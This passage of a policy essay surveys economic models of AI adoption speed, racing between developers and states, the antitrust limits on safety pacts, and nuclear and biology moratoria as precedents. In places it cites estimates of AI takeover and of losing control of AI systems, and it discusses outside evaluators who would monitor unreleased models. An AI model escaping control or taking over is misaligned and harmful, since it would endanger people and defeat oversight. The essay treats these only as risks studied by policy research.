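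The best path is also typically convex, with adoption starting slowly and then speeding up. The expected loss is proportional to the probability of disaster, so each time that probability halves, the planner can tolerate roughly twice as much potential damage. In the version of the example where the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula implies that about 3 percent of sectors should have switched after 20 years, 29 percent after 30 and 78 percent after 40. This shape depends on sectors differing in how much damage the technology could do. If they differed instead in how much they gained from it, learning would tend to make adoption slow down over time.

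Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so a trapped sector's losses grow as the technology improves. Suppose that sector loses 1 unit in the first year and the discount rate is 4 percent. Its total loss is 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71 units, if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and 1/(0.04 − 0.038), or 500 units, if it improves by 3.8 percent. The future benefits grow too, but delaying adoption by a year gives up only one year of them.

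These figures are extreme because 3.8 percent is close to the discount rate. The result also depends on damage growing in step with capability and exceeding the technology's benefits. If improvements made a technology more useful without making it more dangerous, faster growth would be a reason to adopt it sooner. Even in the example, about 5 percent of sectors use the faster-growing technology after 20 years, compared with 3 percent for the slower one.

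Left alone, firms would adopt too early, because they count only the part of the damage that they would suffer themselves. A uniform tax on using the technology, with the same rate for everyone, can delay them but cannot change the order in which they adopt, and that order may be wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Suppose it would do 5 units of damage, of which the platforms would bear 1, while AI failures in warehouses would do 2 units of damage, all borne by the warehouse owners. It would be better for society if the warehouses adopted first. Under any uniform tax, the platforms would adopt first, because they would suffer less damage themselves.

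A uniform tax can therefore produce the best result only if the sectors that threaten society most are also those whose own firms would lose most. A different tax for each sector would always work in the model, but the government would need to know in detail how much damage each sector could do. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a simpler "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars the others until a fixed date. If firms in every sector ignore some of the damage, some sandbox always does better than leaving them alone.

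The case for delay also rests on the assumption that society learns about the technology at the same rate whether every sector uses it or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption mainly for simplicity. It is plausible for a flaw that researchers can find in a laboratory, but Collingridge's dilemma is about effects that appear only with use.

### Learning through use

Gans (2024) reverses that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, a government chooses how widely people may use AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. If no one uses AI in the first period, the government begins the second knowing no more about whether it is harmful.

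Suppose full use brings benefits of 10 in each period, but a harmful technology also does 110 of damage. The government values the second period at 0.9 times the first. If the chance of harm is 12 percent, full use in the first period has an expected loss of 3.2 (0.12 × 110 − 10), but it reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful. If the government can then withdraw a harmful technology, the second period is worth about 7.9 (0.9 × 0.88 × 10), which outweighs the first-period loss. Learning from the first period raises the highest chance of harm the government should accept from about 9 percent to about 16 percent.

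When nobody can reverse adoption, learning pulls a government towards the middle. At a 7 percent chance of harm, a government that could not learn would allow full use at once. One that could learn would start with about 68 percent of the economy, so that less of it would be stuck if the news was bad. At a 10 percent chance of harm, a government that could not learn would allow no use at all, while one that could would start with about 44 percent. (Some formulas in the manuscript appear to contain slips, so these figures come directly from the payoffs it sets out.)

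Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption. The table shows how each way of learning changes the best level of early adoption, compared with a government that learns nothing:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning through use** | Favours more early adoption | Less if the technology looks worthwhile on balance, and often more if it does not |
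| **Learning in the lab** | No change | Less if the technology looks worthwhile on balance, and no change if it does not |

The two papers disagree mostly about where evidence comes from. Gans accepts that tests before release work well when the real world behaves like the laboratory, as it often does for drugs and building materials. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. Generative AI might discourage students at first by making assessment harder, then help them by providing personal tutors, and a short trial could miss the later benefit.

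His assumption about scale favours large trials. If use by 1 percent of the economy has only a 1 percent chance of exposing a harm, small pilots are nearly useless. But drug trials often expose serious problems with a few thousand volunteers, and early results from a small group could make both full adoption and complete delay look unwise. His model also assumes that harm appears within one period or not at all. With a danger like leaded petrol, learning through use can be slow as well as harmful.

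Gans was writing mainly about lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Even in his irreversible case, using AI in less of the economy limits the damage, and a second period always follows. If the first serious failure could kill everyone, limiting AI to 44 percent of the economy might be no safer than using it everywhere.

### Both kinds of learning at once

A cautious launch combines use with time. Return to the technology that yields 10 or −100, and suppose the builder can launch it at half scale now and decide on the other half a year later. Each half brings half the gain or loss, and delay reduces the second half's gain to 4.5. If waiting alone has a 30 percent chance of exposing a danger and a half-scale launch has a 60 percent chance, the options compare as follows:

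- Building everything now is worth 4.5.
- Waiting a year is worth 3.55 + 5 × 0.3, or 5.05.
- Launching half now is worth about 5.5. The first half is worth 2.25, and the second is worth 0.95 × 4.5 − 0.05 × 0.4 × 50, or about 3.3.

The staged launch is the best option because it produces more evidence and risks only half the loss. If waiting alone had an even chance of exposing the danger, it would be worth 6.05 and would be the best option instead. The staged launch would also lose its advantage if half-scale use could cause the full loss of 100. It would then be worth about 4.0, less than building everything at once, because people would learn too late to prevent any harm.

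In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, knowledge can grow as a technology scales up and as time passes, and the two can interact. A side effect might appear only after a technology has operated at large scale for years, and new evidence might change what an old test result means. They designed their speed limit for a regulator who does not know how much evidence scaling up or waiting will produce.

At each date, the regulator works out how far she would scale the technology if she controlled it herself and knew only what she knows then. That level becomes the cap. The firm may stay below the cap but may not exceed it. The regulator can raise the cap faster after good news and may stop raising it after bad news. She never lowers it, because nobody in the model can scale the technology back down.

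Koh and Sanguanmoo prove two theorems about this rule. The first is that no other rule, including a tax, gives society a better worst-case result. This holds whatever extra information the firm has, and even if the regulator doesn't know how strongly the firm prefers risk. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, the regulator cannot do better than her own plan. If the firm knows more, it can use that knowledge to go slower but not to exceed the cap. A firm that likes risk more than society does will hold back only when the news is bad enough for society to want caution too.

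According to the second theorem, among the rules with this full guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may rush ahead or hold back to influence the next version.

The theorems depend on strong assumptions:

- The technology is either good, so that more of it is always better, or bad, so that more is always worse.
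- The firm knows at least as much about it as the regulator does.
- The firm is at least as willing to take risks as society is.
- For the second theorem, the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

The assumption about the firm's appetite for risk seems the most likely to fail outside AI. A vaccine maker that earns a small share of the benefits but could lose everything in lawsuits may move more slowly than society would like, and a cap cannot make it go faster. The theorems also concern the worst case, so a regulator who knew a lot about the firm might get a better average result from another rule. The theorems give the form of the limit but not its level, which still depends on someone's estimate of the danger.

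Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo thought the 2023 call to pause AI training looked premature in hindsight, because larger systems had by then taught people a great deal and caused no significant harm. That is good evidence that scaling up can be informative, but weaker evidence that it was the right choice in 2023, because a bad gamble can also turn out well. In the worked example, building at once turns out well 95 percent of the time even when waiting is the better choice.

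### How productive safety research has to be

A delay can also give researchers time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to allow for this by letting a bad technology become good over time. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger each month of research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026) studies what a regulator can promise without knowing this rate in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

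The regulator makes two promises about a leading AI laboratory. The *risk ceiling* keeps the monthly hazard of catastrophe, summed over three companies, at or below about 0.05. The *development deadline* limits the delay of any capability to 12 months relative to full speed, so that a rival cannot overtake the leader. At full speed, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, so the deadline allows 30 months.

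Without any safety research, the hazard of merely operating the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate of productivity, and the whole reduction would take about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57 percent as productive as that estimate, the reduction would take more than 30 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

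Gan then describes a plan that does keep them if research is at least 69 percent as productive as the central estimate. Between 57 and 69 percent, he cannot tell whether any plan would work. The laboratory first uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, during which its computing power quadruples. It can then repeat the original 18-month development path with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50, and use the rest for more safety research.

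The probability of catastrophe is 8 percent at the lowest productivity for which this plan works, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The 75 percent figure uses the central estimate of productivity, and full speed would be even more dangerous at the lower one. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value from the first two years, because the laboratory serves nobody until month 30. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as the central estimate, a plan with 7.5 months of initial research would be enough to keep both promises. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value, and the risk of catastrophe would also be about 8 percent.

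These inputs are forecasters' judgments, not measurements, and the results follow from one group's beliefs. The 75 percent figure comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan got his central productivity estimate by assuming that a year's pause would result in the 40 percent risk that the same group expects from a stricter safety regime. Other forecasters and the AI researchers in the survey Jones cites put the danger much lower. Gan also mentions a 25 percent estimate for AI takeover by 2100. More generally, anyone who promises both safety and a short delay is assuming a minimum productivity for safety research, and should be able to defend that assumption.

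Gan also works out when one more month of research is worth taking. Let m be the knowledge gained in that month, scaled so that a small gain m reduces later hazards by about the fraction m. Let A be the total hazard still ahead, and w the hazard of running the present system for that month. If the laboratory then follows the same path as before, the extra month reduces the total hazard when m × A is greater than w.

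At the start of the full-speed path, with safety research at its usual level, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is 0.002, so waiting a month removes about 0.12 of hazard and adds almost none. By month 16, the system is dangerous to operate and little of the path remains for new knowledge to make safer, so waiting another month would add more hazard than it removed.

If research does nothing, m is zero, and slowing down can easily make matters worse. In Gan's scenario, a rule that cut the laboratory's capability research to 7.7 percent of its computing power would then add to the state risk and raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, but only because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory gets through the later, more dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if moving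 faster were itself dangerous.

The best time for a pause depends on whether knowledge from weaker systems still applies to stronger ones. If it applies fully, a year of extra safety research at the very start lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause does better. If half of the knowledge becomes obsolete along the way and research on the strongest systems is three times as productive, the best pause starts in month 9. It leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. But even a late pause must begin before the hazard exceeds the ceiling, because later knowledge cannot undo danger that people have already faced.

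Better measurements of safety research would therefore be valuable even if they didn't make any system safer, because a regulator could use them to work out which promises she could keep and how much service customers would have to give up. She still wouldn't know how long the leader could delay without losing its lead. Gan models the rival as a fixed limit of 12 months, but a real rival would decide how fast to move partly by watching the leader.

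## Why competitors may fail to restrain themselves

Developers deciding whether to slow down have to guess what their rivals will do. Private caution can fail even if they would all prefer a slower pace. A developer may keep the gains from going ahead while everyone shares the losses, or it may cut its safety work because a rival is close behind. Even a careful, public-spirited developer may mistakenly go ahead after everyone else has correctly decided to stop.

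### When the catastrophe cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on anyone's decision to race. It argues against the intuition that a builder would be more careful with a technology whose failure would destroy the builder too. That intuition seems to follow from Koh and Sanguanmoo's analysis, in which a builder takes too many risks because it bears only part of the harm.

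Suppose two companies can each release a system that has a 10 percent chance of ruining both. The company that releases first gains 1 if nothing goes wrong, and each loses D in a catastrophe. If a company expects its rival to go ahead, its expected payoff is −0.1D if it waits and 0.9 − 0.1D if it releases first. Releasing first is better by 0.9, however large D is.

The result assumes that the danger is the same whoever wins. If waiting would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9, perhaps because the rival would feel able to take more care, the company should wait whenever D is above 90. So the prospect of a shared catastrophe deters a competitor only if it believes its own restraint would make the catastrophe less likely. A small laboratory among many may reasonably doubt this, but one of two leaders has less reason to.

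*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the harm a laboratory imposes on others from the contest to be first. The distinction matters because a laboratory made to pay for all the harm it causes might still rush to be first.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model of this contest that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

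A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, n identical teams each win with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, where μ measures the role of capability. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the enmity between teams. The same cut adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if μ/(en) is above 1. More teams, more enmity or a smaller role for capability therefore all lower the level of safety.

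Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 45% |

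Surprisingly, competing teams are less safe when they know each other's capabilities. The leading team then takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it cuts safety heavily if a rival is close behind. Teams without this information can't react to a close race because they don't know it is close.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

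In this very simple model, teams choose once, cannot respond to each other afterwards, and always lose speed by being careful. A real laboratory might find that a more reliable system is also easier to build on. The percentages are useful for comparing situations but shouldn't be read as forecasts.

### Whether fewer competitors would be safer

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. In this model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger part goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

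In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms until their number passes a critical point, after which the expected value is negative but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is the same cancellation as in the two-company example, and above the critical number it leads firms into a race they would all rather not run.

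The critical number also affects which policies work. Giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they use part of the added computing power for precautions, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A tax on chips could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can gain by credibly committing to a slower, safer approach, since its competitors should respond by slowing down too.

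A company can call for regulation while investing billions in AI without being hypocritical. It may want rules that hold back its rivals as much as itself, so that it can be careful without falling behind. Andreessen's "bootlegger", who wants rules that keep newcomers out, would make the same public statements. The details of the proposed rule are better evidence of the motive, particularly whether it slows the largest firms.

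Models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025) studied players who compete through an unsafe activity that could kill them all if it passes an unknown threshold. In his model, a second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. If that is right, merging ten laboratories into three would achieve little unless it removed the most reckless one. The case for fewer developers is therefore weaker than the 2013 and 2026 models alone suggest. Merging the industry would also concentrate power.

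### One optimist among many

Restraint can fail without any rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom could take a step that affects the rest. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, a problem Bostrom and his co-authors call the *unilateralist's curse*.

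If 20 laboratories could each publish a dangerous result, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. With 100 laboratories, the chance is above 99 percent. To reduce the chance to 5 percent with 20 laboratories, each would need an error rate of about one in 400.

The calculation assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they all read the same papers and consult the same experts, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that anyone publishes could be close to 5 percent. Real cases fall between these two extremes. The curse matters most when many people can act and one action is enough, as with publishing a method, and less for training the largest AI models, which few organisations can afford.

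Making builders pay for the harm they cause would not solve this problem, because they already care about avoiding harm. Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity* that discourages people from acting alone. If two of the 20 laboratories had to agree before anyone published, the chance of a mistaken release would fall from 64 percent to about 26 percent, and requiring a majority would make it negligible.

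A group can also be too cautious. If each of 20 laboratories independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a useful result, requiring all of them to agree would block that result 64 percent of the time. Requiring several laboratories to agree, but not all, would stop a lone optimist from going ahead without giving a lone pessimist a veto.

### How rivals could hold each other back

Competitors who meet repeatedly can respond to one another, which the 2013 model doesn't allow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed below 1. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below it. If either goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

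*Racing* means advancing at full speed, and *pacing* from a tie at the threshold means advancing only as fast as safety does. Let safety rise at 0.5 per period. Each unit of a firm's own capability adds 2 to the logarithm of its profit, and each unit of its rival's takes away 1. Whether the firms race depends on the hazard:

- **Below 0.5.** If both firms race, each gains an extra 0.5 units of capability per period, so profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. That outweighs the hazard, and the firms cannot sustain pacing.
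- **Between 0.5 and 1.** Both would be better off pacing. But a firm that slows down alone gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth, which is more than the hazard it avoids. Either outcome can last, depending on what each expects of the other.
- **Above 1.** Perpetual racing cannot last, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

At a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm, relative to current profit, and racing forever is worth about 0.34. At these values, the firms can secure the 0.40 if each paces as long as the other does and races forever once the other stops, because the threat of a race deters both from starting one.

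Pacing is easier when safety progress is faster and firms are more patient, but harder when firms are slow to see what their rivals are doing, because one firm can build a lasting lead before the other responds. With the numbers above, pacing can be sustained only if each firm's internal progress becomes visible within about 0.6 periods. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on models it has not yet released.

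This result is compatible with Armstrong and his co-authors' finding that information increases danger, because the two apply to different situations. Knowing that a rival is close is harmful if firms can respond only by cutting safety, as in a single contest, but it helps if they can use the knowledge to reward restraint and punish its absence. An evaluator might provide much of the benefit with less of the harm by confirming that a company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how capable its system was.

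Fudenberg and Koh's result gives only limited support to leaving firms alone. The firms in their model count a disaster only as lost profit. A society that also counted deaths would want pacing at hazards well below 0.5, where the firms race. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about those deaths would pace more readily. The model also has just two firms and a safety threshold that rises at the same rate whatever they do.

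### What competitors may agree

A written agreement to slow down would be simpler than an unspoken understanding, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade in the United States, and courts treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as one of the clearest violations. Companies can face criminal fines, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

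Competitors who agree to restrain themselves may be sued under antitrust law, and safety is a difficult defence. A professional society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that argument, holding that competitors could not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful, since that was a question for Congress. No court has ruled on an agreement to pause training AI models, which differs somewhat from a ban on price competition.

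The issue became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for the industry to slow down. Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in the legal news service Law360, suggest that the essay began a new phase in the debate. Lawyers now treat safety pacts between AI companies as an antitrust risk.

Antitrust officials have good reason to be suspicious of agreements between competitors to hold back. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Engineers at the three companies had met for years to discuss technical standards, and an AI safety pact might look similar from outside. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, firms pace themselves because it raises their profits, and an antitrust official might notice the higher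 profits before the lower risk.

Companies still have several lawful options. Each can decide alone to slow down, and American law generally allows competitors to behave alike if they have not agreed to do so. They can lobby together for a rule that binds them all. They can also set technical standards jointly, although courts may ask whether a standard excludes rivals unfairly. Congress could turn a specific private safety agreement into institutional restraint by exempting it from antitrust law and appointing an official to supervise it and check that it was about safety.

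### Whether states would choose to pause

Antitrust law doesn't restrict agreements between governments, but nobody can force governments to keep them. Many critics of a moratorium on superintelligence argue that each country would gain by continuing while the other stopped. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a two-state model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that a pause can serve a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition.

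In the model, each of two states either races, with a 15 percent chance that its system causes a catastrophe, or pauses to maximise safety. A state that pauses is at a disadvantage but may still win. A safe victory is worth 1, while both states lose C in a catastrophe, and C can be far greater than 1. The outcome also depends on how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how uncertain the technology is.

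A simplified example shows how C changes the choice. Suppose two equal states compete, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races while its rival pauses wins 90 percent of the time.

If the rival pauses, pausing too is worth 0.5, while racing is worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is better if C is above about 2. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135C and racing 0.425 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only if C is above about 22. Three of the four "worlds" that Roussel and his co-authors describe appear in this example:

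- With C below 2, both states race (*preemption*).
- With C between 2 and 22, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race if it didn't (*trust*).
- With C above 22, each would pause whatever the other did (*safe harmony*).

The remaining world, *subversion*, can arise only when the states are unequal. The leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake the leader.

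So a race between states isn't inevitable in the model, and whether one occurs depends on what leaders believe about C. An official who thinks of losing control of an AI system as an expensive accident may put C at 2, while one who expects human extinction may put it far above 22. Roussel and his co-authors concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing because experts and the public are more worried. They cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But American polls are weak evidence of what the American government believes, and almost no evidence of what the Chinese government believes.

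### How long an agreement could last

To trust each other, both states need a way to tell whether the other is cheating, and enough time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much time they would have. In his calculation, the follower is six months behind the leader and makes about 81 percent of its initial progress by picking up the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer ideas left to pick up, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

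The time a secret programme needs to catch up shrinks during a pause, because both countries keep adding computing power. A programme that started a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would need only 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

Gan then asks when a country would gain by cheating. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other country finds out in time. Since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, a country is better off complying if it has at least a 32 percent chance of being caught in time, so inspectors don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat.

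Shorter intervals require more intensive monitoring. Reaching a 32 percent chance costs each country 0.86 when the interval is 12 months. At 6.9 months it costs 1.5, which is everything they gain by cooperating (2.5 − 1.0). The interval falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on the countries would rather race. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last until month 31.8, but if it were twice as expensive, the countries would never sign. Gan had in mind an AI Futures Project proposal for a five-year pause, which is much longer than the agreement would last in any of these cases.

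The exact dates mean little, because Gan chose the payoffs and says no evidence guides some of them. His model also omits the risk that inspections might expose military secrets. In the model, a cheater gains by temporarily overtaking the frozen leader, although in his calibration the leader still reaches the final level of capability first. If a temporary lead is useless, cheating is less tempting than he assumes.

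The benefits of a pause depend just as much on assumptions. In Gan's scenario, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent if the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's programme. If the second programme continues and remains risky, the chance with the pause is 79 percent. An agreement that ends with one country winning safely therefore needs some plan for the country that finishes second.

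### What nuclear weapons suggest

Rivals have faced this kind of choice before. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium and other raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running.

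In negotiations over the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, the Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. It tested its own bomb in August 1949. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that look for lessons in this history. The studies attribute the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

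That is a warning for AI, because the pause in Gan's model freezes the gap between the two countries, and a government that is behind may see this as the main purpose of the agreement. The Soviet Union could also expect to build a bomb within a few years, partly because its spies had learned so much about the American design. The offer would probably have looked better to a government that expected to stay behind, or expected a race to kill its own people.

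The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, was more successful. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but nine have it today.

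The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only partly responsible for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, since American security guarantees also persuaded allies such as West Germany that they didn't need a bomb. The treaty has also failed in important cases. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while under inspection, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The nuclear powers still have about 12,000 warheads between them.

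The NPT mostly restrained countries that did not have nuclear weapons. Hatz cites an argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and had a common interest in stopping other countries from getting the weapons. An AI agreement on the same model might stop new countries from building the most powerful systems, but it would not restrain the race between the leaders. Limiting the leaders is closer to what Baruch attempted.

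Hatz also lists critics' reasons for doubting the comparison. AI is a general-purpose technology, so a country that gives it up loses far more than a weapon. It is digital and hard to detect, private companies develop much of it, and it changes quickly. Experts also disagree about the danger, whereas nobody doubted after Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could destroy a city.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because few factories can make them and large data centres are hard to hide. But while physics largely determines how much uranium a bomb needs, better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given level of AI. An agreement that counted chips would therefore have to keep lowering its limits.

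One difference from the nuclear arms race could make an AI agreement easier to reach. The superpowers had to build large arsenals before each could destroy the other. If a single uncontrolled AI system would threaten its maker as much as anyone else, AI rivals already share that danger, although it will influence them only if they believe it exists.

### If one country slows down alone

The most common objection to restraint in the United States is that China would take the lead. The American Enterprise Institute used this argument against a ban on superintelligence, noting that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment. The objection assumes that Chinese developers would keep the same pace if American ones slowed down.

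ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined this assumption in December 2026. Chinese models are about six or seven months behind American ones, and the analysis estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American work. It compares the companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, who keeps up with less effort but cannot easily go faster than the rider in front.

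Chinese companies follow American laboratories mainly through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also pick up ideas from published research and buy training data at a lower price a few months after American laboratories paid full price for it. Some benefit from stolen secrets.

The longer figure relies on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It estimated that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount to the lead, the four doublings in a 16-fold advantage add a little over three months each. American laboratories could then give up half their computing power and lose about three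 months, or a quarter, of the 13-month lead.

Holding back finished models might reduce the American lead even less. If American companies waited six more months before each release, Chinese companies would have six months' less material to learn from, so the gap might barely change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China and still keep its lead.

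The estimates are uncertain because evidence on distillation is scarce. American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic reports early evidence that hiding its models' full reasoning and taking other precautions has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find ways around this. If the precautions work, China will fall further behind, but an American slowdown would also do less to slow China, because its progress would depend less on American progress.

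Chinese companies also seem to have learned most from American models in programming, where the companies are closest to the frontier. This is a problem for anyone relying on the American lead, because programming is the skill AI systems would need most to speed up AI research.

Delaying releases also doesn't slow research inside the companies, so it doesn't protect against a system that goes wrong before release. It may even make pacing among American companies harder, because each would have several more months of progress that the others couldn't see. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could remove that disadvantage.

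*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) recommends that the United States work on safety both alone and with other countries, and avoid provoking a race with China. A lead lets a country slow down on its own, within limits. In Gan's scenario, it could halt completely for up to 12 months or continue at reduced speed for much longer. A country that wants to halt for longer than its lead allows needs its rival to halt as well.

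## What research moratoria in biology achieved

Scientists compete to be first, but they have sometimes agreed to stop. Since 1974, biologists or their governments have called for a halt to four kinds of work: combining DNA from different species, making pathogens more dangerous, editing genes that children inherit, and building organisms from mirror-image molecules. Each time, they did so before the research had caused any known disaster.

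### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was joining DNA from different sources in a test tube, including DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, a colleague worried that these "recombinant" molecules might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain his staff were safe, so he postponed further work.

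The question became urgent in 1973, when Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues inserted an engineered ring of DNA into *E. coli* and the bacteria copied it. In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone the riskiest experiments. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more drug-resistant.

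The pause lasted about seven months, and the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed it. No academic laboratory is known to have broken it, but nobody can be sure that the Soviet Union complied. Its secret weapons programme was turning to genetic engineering at about that time and later made antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

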